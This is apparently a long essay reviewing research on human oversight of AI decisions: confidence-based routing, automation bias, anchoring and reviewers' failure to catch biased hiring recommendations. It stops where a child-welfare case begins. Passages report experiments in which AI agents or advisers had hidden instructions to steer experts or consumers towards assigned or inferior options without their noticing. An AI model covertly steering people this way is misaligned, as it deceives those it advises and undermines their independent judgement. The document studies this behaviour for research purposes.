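*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request and to rate their confidence in the prediction. GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence rating to 80% of its wrong predictions. No confidence threshold could have sent those errors to a person without also sending every other prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings closely matched its accuracy, so the same confidence-based routing rule can work for one model and fail for another.

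Asking a model to grade its own answer is also risky. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) had models rate each of four possible answers to a question, so the ratings should have added up to 100%. The totals were between 135% and 243% when the user had supplied the answer, and between 198% and 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own.

A confidence score that picks out errors well in one setting may not do so in another. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) studied systems that pass a small model's doubtful answers to a larger model, which also requires deciding which cases to pass on. It measured how well confidence picked out the errors that the larger model could correct, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one test, the Qwen3 models' confidence scored 0.785 in English but 0.618 in Bengali. On a harder test, most combinations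 of model and language scored close to chance, although the larger model could have corrected many answers. An agency that sets its review threshold using English letters and then applies it to Bengali ones may get much less protection than it expects.

Conditions can also change after the organisation has set the threshold. Suppose a change in the law makes 200 previously correct benefit decisions wrong, but the model's confidence in them stays high. In the 5% example with partial review, total errors rise from 354 to 554. The reviewer notices nothing, because she sees only the least confident cases, and those look the same as before. A random sample of 800 of the 8,000 released cases would contain about 40 errors instead of 20. If the reviewer still catches 60%, she finds about 24 instead of 12, which should prompt someone to ask what has changed.

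### When routing protects one group less than another

A confidence threshold can improve overall accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between one group and the rest. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found this in five image and text datasets. One model had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

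A model that relies on such a shortcut can be confident even when it is wrong. On a sentence-pair test, Jones and colleagues let the model answer only the half of the cases it was most confident about. Accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst-performing group, but only from 65% to 75% for the worst-performing group. On a set of photographs, accuracy for the worst-performing group fell as the model declined more cases.

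The overall share of errors that reach a reviewer can hide such a gap. Suppose the 500 errors in the 5% example are split equally between two groups of applicants, 250 each. The least confident fifth of cases contains 80% of the first group's errors and 40% of the second group's. The reviewer still sees 60% of all errors, so 354 errors still remain after review. But the reviewer corrects 120 errors for the first group and only 60 for the second.

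People whose cases go to human review more often can be disadvantaged by it. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) consider loan applications in which the AI withholds uncertain predictions and a loan officer decides alone. Lenders often have less data, or noisier data, on groups they used to exclude, so predictions about those groups are more often uncertain. Those applicants wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer they get. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the officer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones. They consider this legally safer in the UK but are unsure whether it leads to better decisions.

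Counting how many people from each group go to review is therefore only a start. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examined a system that predicts pupils' answers and declines uncertain cases. It declined 19–22% of cases for all gender groups, but the rate rose from 15–18% in Years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in Years 9 to 11. The paper doesn't treat this as unfair, because it finds that the system declined no group's cases more often than their difficulty warranted. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that fairness checks usually cover only broad groups and can miss small subgroups within them. An employer could find equal review rates for men and women and still issue more wrong decisions about older women.

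Jones and colleagues got better results by first training models to be about equally accurate for every group. Letting those models decline cases below a confidence threshold then improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires knowing which group each person in the training data belongs to, which many employers don't know or prefer not to use.

### How people, AI and the two together compare

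The arithmetic suggests that a person checking a good AI system could make its results worse, and experiments show that this often happens. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It compared performance using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

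The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for several tasks. People were better than the AI at identifying birds, and the two together did better still. People were worse than the AI at spotting fake hotel reviews, and involving them made the results less accurate than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

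Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked small samples. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second comparison uses only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the work, but this is a correlation, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

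The averages cover very different tasks, and most of the experiments provide little evidence about long-term use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 accounted for the possibility that people may behave differently after using a tool many times.

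In two recent experiments, people assisted by an AI did worse than the AI alone. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), 233 participants checked facts with AI help. In *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), 95 people judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately, and with AI advice they did better than people without it. Experienced tutors often overrode correct advice, while people with no tutoring experience followed it more consistently and gained more from it.

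In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested both showing people an AI's estimate and dividing cases between people and the AI. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with a Google search link on the screen. When GPT-4o was confident, people who saw its estimate would have done better by following it. When it rated a statement as equally likely to be true or false, they were right 62% of the time. The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones.

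*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found a larger benefit in a question-answering game. People alone got little more than a third of the questions right, but teams of people and AI systems beat the best AI on the team.

| Task | Source | People alone | AI alone | People with AI on every case | Routed by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 90% | – |
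| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 69% | – |
| Checking facts with AI help | *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* | – | 70% | 66% | – |
| Judging Wikipedia statements | Agarwal and colleagues | 69% | 73% | 72% | 75% |
| Checking AI-written sentences | Jain and colleagues | 81% | 88% | – | 89% |
| Answering quiz questions | *AI, Take the Wheel* | just over a third | about three quarters | 82% | – |

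Agarwal and colleagues used what they had learned about their participants to predict how these results would change with a better AI, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. The AI alone was right 86.4% of the time. If people saw its estimate and decided every case, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Routing would send people 13.9% of the statements and reach 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points better than the AI alone. The true gap may be different, because 12 of the 20 apparent AI errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the data.

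### What a weaker reviewer can still add

On a yes-or-no question, a reviewer who always substitutes her own judgement for the AI's replaces its error rate with hers. She helps only on cases where she is more accurate than the AI, but she doesn't have to be more accurate overall. In the DeepMind study, people judged about 81% of all the sentences correctly, and the AI about 88%. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. On the rest, calculated from these figures, people were right about 82% of the time and the AI about 92%.

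Sending people only those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when they could also see the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict. The human judgments were majority votes among several people. A single reviewer would probably have added less, since individual ratings were right only about 75% of the time across the whole set.

A weaker reviewer can also help if she makes different mistakes from the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and AI systems. Adding an AI model to a group of people improved the diagnoses, and so did adding people to a group of AI models, because their errors partly cancelled out. In the question-answering game, only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AI suggestions, so people contributed mainly by choosing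 between them.

An organisation can also limit what a reviewer may change. For example, an editor might be allowed to delete a reference only if a library search fails to find it, and to change nothing else. In the example with 500 errors in 10,000 cases, she might correct only 30% of the errors but spoil only 0.1% of the correct outputs. About 360 errors would remain, fewer than the 390 left by the reviewer who catches twice as many. Her review reduces the total number of errors whenever the model's error rate is above about 0.3%, compared with 3.2% for the other reviewer, so she would remain useful with a much better model.

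Sometimes the reviewer has information that the model was never given. An official who remembers that pensioners are exempt from the income test for a heating grant may be slower and less accurate than the AI on most questions about the grant. But the AI can assign full confidence to a notice that leaves out the exemption, and a department that reviews only low-confidence notices would publish it without consulting her. To use her knowledge, the department would have to send her every notice that affects pensioners, whatever its confidence score.

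## Automation bias: why reviewers accept wrong outputs

A reviewer's detection rate depends partly on the AI, because seeing its output changes which evidence she looks at and how she reads it. A recruiter who would have noticed six years of relevant experience in a résumé may miss it when a low score appears next to the applicant's name. The calculations so far have left out this effect by treating the detection rate as a trait of the reviewer alone.

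*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a classic test of automation bias. Eighty student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator (Aviation Today, *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer*, 2000). Half had only the instruments to rely on. The other half also had a computer that monitored the instruments, announced events and recommended responses. The computer was usually right and the instruments always were, so a student who kept checking the instruments could catch every mistake the computer made.

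When the computer failed to announce an event, students who had the computer missed the event about 41% of the time, while students with only the instruments missed about 3% of the same events. These misses are called omission errors. When the computer recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, students made a commission error, meaning they took the wrong action, about 65% of the time.

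*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, which makes the same kind of comparison, concludes that the omission errors come from having the aid and not from a general tendency towards complacency. It also reports that people with the aid did modestly better on the events where the aid worked. An aid can therefore cause automation bias and still be worth having. Suppose it cuts missed events from 3% to 1% when it works, and people miss 41% of the events it fails to announce. They are better off with it as long as it overlooks fewer than 5% of events. (Commission errors would lower that limit.)

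The error rates don't show why the students made mistakes. One student may have read the instruments and believed the computer anyway, while another may never have looked at them. More prominent instruments might help the second student but would do little for the first.

### Staying close to the first answer

Because of the anchoring effect, it matters whether a recruiter judges a résumé before or after seeing its score. A number from a colleague can have the same effect as one from a computer.

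In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, gave them a list of which of the five answers were correct, and asked what mark the exercise deserved. About half the teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the proposed mark was too harsh. The rest saw one with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the proposed mark was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

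Anyone could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers. When a colleague proposed a mark that was 3 points off, the teachers' own marks still missed the fair one by an average of 1.38 points in the harsh case and 1.93 in the lenient case. Roughly half to two thirds of the error therefore remained after a professional reviewed the mark with the answer key in view. Anchoring probably explains much of this, but perhaps not all. Every teacher saw a proposed mark, so nobody knows how far off their marks would have been without one, and some teachers may just dislike giving anyone a 2.

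A reviewer can partly correct a model's score without changing the outcome for the person concerned. Suppose a model gives a résumé 40 points, and a recruiter who would have given it 80 on her own settles on 60. If interviews start at 65, the applicant is still rejected.

### Checking less of the evidence

Anchoring can affect a reviewer who has read the whole file. A reviewer who already has an answer may also read less of the file, because the question looks settled, or may read the part that contradicts the answer without taking it in. An approval log looks the same in all three cases.

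Reviewers may not know what they checked. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights with opportunities for both omission and commission errors. When the pilots described their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A recruiter who says she checked the employment dates may be sincere but wrong, so a ticked box marked "dates checked" is weak evidence that she did.

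Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this in a later analysis, and conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

Online workers gave wrong outputs no extra attention in an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on a table with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on one with a correct figure.

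Reviewers caught 82% of the figures with a typo-like mistake, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the task's definitions, although the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. Some may have stopped looking too soon. Others probably looked but didn't understand, which is a lack of knowledge rather than automation bias.

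People who use AI agents also decide how much of the work to delegate. Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use the same agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and they completed less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the study cannot show that delegation caused the errors. But the results suggest that an employer who counts finished tasks might reward the people who check the agent's work least.

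### Trusting the source too much

The Greek experiment can separate trust in AI from anchoring because the proposed mark was the same whether teachers believed it came from an AI or a colleague. In the harsh case, teachers missed the fair mark by 1.58 points when they believed the proposal came from an AI and by 1.38 when they believed it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.30 points, or 22% of the error under the colleague label. Without the adjustment, the increase is only about 14%.

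In the lenient case, the label made no significant difference. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41, so an effect as large as the one in the harsh case is still possible. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed between the two cases. If hiring works the same way, which the experiment did not test, recruiters would be less willing to raise an unfairly low score from an AI than one from a colleague.

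It isn't clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing a strict AI as competent. That explanation fits poorly with the teachers' ratings, which put the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases, though by less in the harsh one. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark and may have been justifying their choice. Their average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5, so people who say they don't trust an AI with a job may still leave its work unchanged.

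For the online workers, attitudes did predict performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues found that attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did, but they could not assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

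*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a task where people classified samples using biased AI advice. Participants who accepted the advice more readily also tended to trust AI more in healthcare, a moderate correlation of 0.35. Among participants who had received no warning, 81.6% said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, which suggests that people can notice that a system makes mistakes and still miss some of them.

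Doctors trained in AI can also be misled. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan, 44 in all according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group was offered error-free suggestions. For the other group, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six cases, according to the newsletter AI-Rx.

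The doctors with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, averaging about 73% against about 85% for the others. The trial shows that AI training doesn't prevent all automation bias, though AI-Rx concludes more broadly that training doesn't prevent it. Since every doctor had taken the course, we can't tell from the result whether untrained doctors would have done even worse.

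### When errors are rare

A reviewer of an accurate system mostly sees correct outputs. Her attention will drift, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators, and even if she stays alert, she has reason to act on fewer of her suspicions.

Suppose something about a score strikes a recruiter as odd. This happens with 70% of the wrong scores and 10% of the right ones. If *e* is the share of scores that are wrong, the chance that an odd-looking score really is wrong is

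0.7*e* / (0.7*e* + 0.1(1 − *e*))

When one score in ten is wrong, a score that looks suspicious to the reviewer has about a 44% chance of being wrong. When one in a hundred is wrong, that chance falls to about 7%, so she opens about fifteen files to find one mistake. After a few weeks she will probably stop following up on scores that look only slightly odd. That may be a sensible use of her time, but she catches a smaller share of the errors.

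A similar effect is well known from visual search, where people looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare. In the earlier example, the reviewer still corrected 60% of the model's errors after improvements to the model reduced them from 100 to 40 in 1,000 scores. In practice, she might well have corrected a smaller share because she saw errors less often.

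Most of the recent experiments provide little evidence of how reviewers treat a system that is usually right, because their participants saw errors so often. Every proposed mark in the Greek experiment was wrong, as were four of the last seven figures that the online workers checked. Half the cases shown to one group in the medical trial contained a planted error. An employer would be unlikely to keep using a model that erred this often. The flight simulation is closer to ordinary use because its computer was right most of the time, and its participants had a high omission rate.

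Beck and colleagues tested whether early experience of a system changes how people review it. Half of the online workers saw three wrong figures at the start, and half saw three correct ones. The two groups judged the next seven about equally well. But ten tables are far too few for anyone to get used to a reliable system, so the result may not apply to a recruiter who has gone three months without finding a mistake.

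### The effort of disagreeing

Most review screens make it easier to accept the system's output than to change it. Accepting a score may take one click, while changing it means entering a new score, giving a reason and perhaps defending that reason to a manager.

Beck and colleagues tested a mild version of this. Half the online workers could mark a figure as wrong and move on, while the other half also had to type in the correct value. The second group marked fewer figures as wrong and let more errors through, even though each correction was just one number from a table they were already looking at.

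Participants with the extra work also rejected fewer correct figures, which made up for the errors they missed. They were slightly more accurate than the other group in a simple comparison (68% against 66%), and about equally accurate in a regression that accounted for other differences between participants. The extra effort seems to have discouraged weak objections as well as good ones.

Whether such a hurdle is harmful depends on how often the AI is wrong. The earlier reviewer corrects 60% of wrong outputs and spoils 2% of right ones. If she had to fill in a form for every change, these rates might fall to 50% and 1%. These hypothetical numbers show how the balance between corrected and spoiled outputs shifts over 10,000 fully reviewed cases.

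| AI error rate | Errors left without the form | Errors left with the form |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 276 | 198 |
| 5% | 390 | 345 |
| 20% | 960 | 1,080 |

The form reduces total errors if fewer than about 9% of the AI's outputs are wrong, and increases them above that rate. An employer who cares more about wrongly rejected applicants than wrongly invited ones would want to make this calculation separately for each kind of error.

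Half the online workers could also earn a 75 pence bonus by finishing among the most accurate tenth. The bonus made no difference to their accuracy, perhaps because it was too small or because they were already trying as hard as they could. Both the typing and the bonus were far weaker than the pressures of a real workplace. For example, the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides risked much more than a few seconds of their time by disagreeing.

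### Following an agent when no answer is wrong

All of these experiments used tasks with a known right answer. Much expert work involves choosing between defensible options, where a reviewer can follow the AI every time without making an identifiable mistake.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) gave such work to 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. Each used an AI agent to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative and advised the cooperative whether to expand or end an advisory programme. They had to make four analytical decisions. One, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs.

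Unknown to the participants, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour each time. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8, had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned side. It also had to stay honest, leave the data alone and give way if the data clearly favoured the other option.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Those who had taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if it disagreed with them than if it agreed.

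The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant. The agent may have influenced the recommendation indirectly, since how someone measures productivity partly determines whether they conclude that the programme worked. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

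Afterwards, participants mostly remembered their decisions correctly, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. An auditor reading these explanations would have seen sensible reasons from a qualified analyst and no sign that a coin flip was behind them.

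It is debatable whether this is automation bias, because the agent made an honest case for a reasonable option, and it isn't irrational to be persuaded by a good argument. Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to know whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Jana Lasser of the University of Graz points out in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* (2026) that the task was fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and she suspects that people are easier to sway on things that matter less to them. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen's team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

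The agent was also useful. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the study, 6% of analyses done with the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without AI. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without AI. An organisation that removed the agent to protect its analysts' independence could end up with worse analyses.

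A second analyst is a less reliable check on the first when both use an agent with the same lean. If each follows that lean 86% of the time, independently of the other, they will agree on about 76% of such decisions, compared with 50% if they both tossed coins. Their manager may take the extra agreement as confirmation, when much of it comes from the software they share.

People can find an AI adviser helpful even when it steers them towards a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options for financial or emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after talking to an AI adviser. The researchers designed one option in each decision to be best, but some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior one. These advisers made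 the odds of people preferring the inferior option roughly five to eight times higher, yet at least three quarters of the participants called them helpful.

### Which experiments isolate the AI label

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. If they are right, a doctor who follows a wrong suggestion from ChatGPT makes much the same mistake as one who follows a colleague's wrong note, and "automation bias" describes an error that is common in hospitals even without automation.

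Testing this means keeping the wrong information the same and changing only its supposed author. Most experiments on automation bias compare something else.

| Experiment | What differed between the groups | Compares AI advice with no advice | Isolates the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | A computer aid or none | Yes | No |
| *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* | Biased AI advice or none | Yes | No |
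| Goulas and colleagues | The same mark, labelled as a colleague's or an AI's | No | Yes |
| Beck and colleagues | The effort of correcting, the early errors and the bonus | No | No |
| Qazi and colleagues | Flawed or error-free suggestions from ChatGPT | No | No |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | Which option the agent favoured | No, for the agent's lean | No |
| Sabour and colleagues | The adviser's hidden goal | Only before and after the advice | No |

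The medical trial had no comparison group without access to ChatGPT, so it is unclear how much the flawed suggestions hurt doctors' performance. Doctors who received them scored about 12 points lower than those who received error-free ones. If unaided doctors would have scored 85%, the flawed suggestions caused the whole gap. If they would have scored 73%, the flawed suggestions did not lower scores on average, and the error-free ones raised the other group's scores. Both effects could easily have contributed.

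*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* compared people who received AI advice with an unaided group. Participants classified images by their mix of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong advice on one mix. People with the advice made more errors than unaided people on that mix and almost none on the others. The task was easy, so the advice must have misled them. The University of Washington's résumé experiment, described in *People mirror AI systems hiring biases study finds* (2025), also had participants choose without recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants' choices followed them about 90% of the time. But wrong advice from another person might have misled participants in both experiments just as much.

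Only the Greek experiment directly tests the argument of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, and it mostly supports it. When a wrong mark came from a colleague, the teachers' own marks were off from the fair mark by well over a point. Labelling the wrong mark as AI-generated increased that error by at most a fifth, and only when the mark was too harsh. One experiment with a single type of task can't settle the matter, and this one covers only commission errors. Teachers couldn't make omission errors because there was no case in which a human or AI grader should have raised an alarm but didn't.

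If recruiters are misled because they know a score came from software, an employer could hide its source. If a wrong score misleads them whatever its source, hiding the source won't help much, and the employer has to consider whether recruiters should see a score before making up their minds. Even then, automation exposes recruiters to more scores, because a model supplies one for each of the 500 applicants, while a colleague might offer an opinion on only a few difficult résumés.

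Accepting a wrong output also isn't always bias, because sometimes the evidence warrants giving an output a lot of weight. If a model is right 95% of the time, and a recruiter can't tell which scores are wrong and would be right only 80% of the time herself, she should accept every score. Each wrong score she accepts is a commission error, but she isn't biased. This objection doesn't apply to the flight simulation, where the students had instruments that were always right, or to the Greek experiment, where the answers came already marked. In most office work, nobody can say so confidently what the reviewer should have believed.

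### Experts, and people who reject good advice

Expertise sometimes seems to protect reviewers. A 2025 survey found weaker effects among experts doing their own work, and Ma, Iqbal and colleagues observed that experts scrutinised the agent's output more. But in the Anthropic study, according to IT之家, research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. In Greece, the effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who had a postgraduate degree or rated their technological skills highly, though Goulas and colleagues advise caution about differences between subgroups.

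These findings may be compatible. An expert doing her own work knows the background to a case and has to live with the result. In an experiment, she is given a stranger's exercise or a fictional cooperative, and only the information the researchers chose to include. A recruiter working through 400 résumés for a department she has never visited is closer to the expert in the experiment than a recruiter filling a post on her own team is, even if she has been recruiting for twenty years.

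Experts can also rely on AI too little. In an experiment with 227 radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that the radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist is concerned about a shadow on an X-ray and the AI flags the same shadow, the AI's result is partly based on evidence she has already considered, so it shouldn't count as fully separate. A radiologist who ignores this overlap can be too sure of a diagnosis when the AI agrees with her, and still give the AI too little weight when it disagrees.

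The online workers sometimes rejected correct outputs in large numbers. The AI's figure for a table from the phone maker BlackBerry was correct, but workers had to know that companies can calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways to see this. Only 21% judged it correctly. The same group let through two thirds of the definition errors but rejected this correct figure because they didn't understand it. Telling them to trust the AI less would not have helped with this table.

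## Whether reviewers correct discriminatory recommendations

A recruiter can read every file carefully, resist the pull of the score and still let a discriminatory model through, because she sees single cases and the bias shows only in totals. Suppose a model recommends 60% of the men who apply for a job and 50% of the women, although the two groups are equally qualified. Out of ten men and ten women, it recommends six men and five women on average, a gap of one. But the gap varies by chance from one batch of twenty to the next, with a standard deviation of

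√(10 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 2.2

With the biased model, women do at least as well as men in about four batches out of ten, and a gap of three or more in either direction appears in roughly 31% of batches. A fair model that recommends 55% of both men and women produces a gap that large in about 26% of batches, so a recruiter who treated such a gap as a warning sign would suspect the fair model nearly as often as the biased one.

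With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the expected gap is 100 and the standard deviation is about 22, so chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The expected gap grows in proportion to the number of applicants, while the chance variation grows with the square root of that number. An auditor would need a little under 400 people from each group for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level.

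A recruiter can spot an error in a single file, such as a misread date, but only an audit of recommendations across many applicants can show whether the model favours one group. Groups may also differ in their qualifications, so the auditor has to compare similarly qualified people before calling a gap in recommendation rates discrimination.

Even with a clear audit result, the recruiter can't tell whom to help. If the model passed women at the same rate as men, 100 of the 500 women it rejects would get through, but nothing in their files necessarily distinguishes them from the other 400. If the employer asks the recruiter to override the model more often, she can only guess which rejections to reverse. The employer has to fix the model or stop using it.

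### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

In the University of Washington's résumé experiment, people chose between candidates of almost equal merit, so bias could be detected only across many choices. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 528 US participants in 1,526 hiring scenarios. Half of the 16 occupations were high-status, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and half were low-status, such as housekeeper and usher.

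Participants had four minutes per scenario to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two qualified candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers dropped any scenario in which a participant chose him, so every remaining choice favoured one race by two to one. All the candidates were men, and their names and memberships of student and heritage associations indicated their race.

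Participants first chose candidates without AI, then with one neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased set of recommendations, in random order. The neutral set contained one candidate from each group. For the moderately biased set, the researchers copied the preferences of three real language models. White candidates made up 83.5% of those models' top choices for high-status jobs when the alternative was a Black candidate, and 61% when it was a Hispanic candidate. The severely biased set contained only the two White candidates. Some participants saw these biases reversed.

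The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates and how often participants did, averaged over the three comparisons.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
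| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were moderately biased, Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between participants' choices and the AI's. Participants measurably departed from the recommendations only when the bias was severe, and then by just 9 to 15 points.

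The four serious candidates were about equally good, so no single choice was a mistake. Someone who can't choose between two candidates may reasonably let a recommendation break the tie, but if many people do this with the same biased model, their combined choices become discriminatory. Each participant also saw a severely biased list only once. A recruiter who saw fifty such lists in a row might well notice the bias, but moderate bias would be much harder to spot.

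Even participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant sometimes followed them. When the AI showed severe bias that matched the familiar stereotype, recommending White candidates for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones, these participants' choices shifted by an average of only 4 percentage points. When equally severe bias ran against the stereotype, they shifted by 49 points. Perhaps participants recognised the stereotypical bias as prejudice and didn't think to look for the reverse. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, but this result was exploratory and few participants were likely to be professional recruiters.

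The experiment also examined the effect of taking an *implicit association test*, which uses the speed at which people sort words and pictures to infer which ideas they link. Employers often use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Some participants took a test of associations between race and social status before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. Those who took it first chose Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13 percentage points more often, and Asian candidates for low-status jobs about 13 percentage points less often.

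These figures are weak evidence for the training. The order of the tasks interacted significantly with job status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. The analysis also found no sign that the test had a larger effect when the AI was biased. The test may have moved people's choices in a less stereotyped direction whatever the AI recommended, which would offset some biased recommendations and distort some fair ones.

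Professionals may not do much better than online volunteers. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory AI as often as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

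### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence that reviewers can correct a system comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to predict outcomes such as a child's removal from home. It gives each report a score from 1 to 20. Workers must investigate the highest-risk reports unless a supervisor approves dropping the case.

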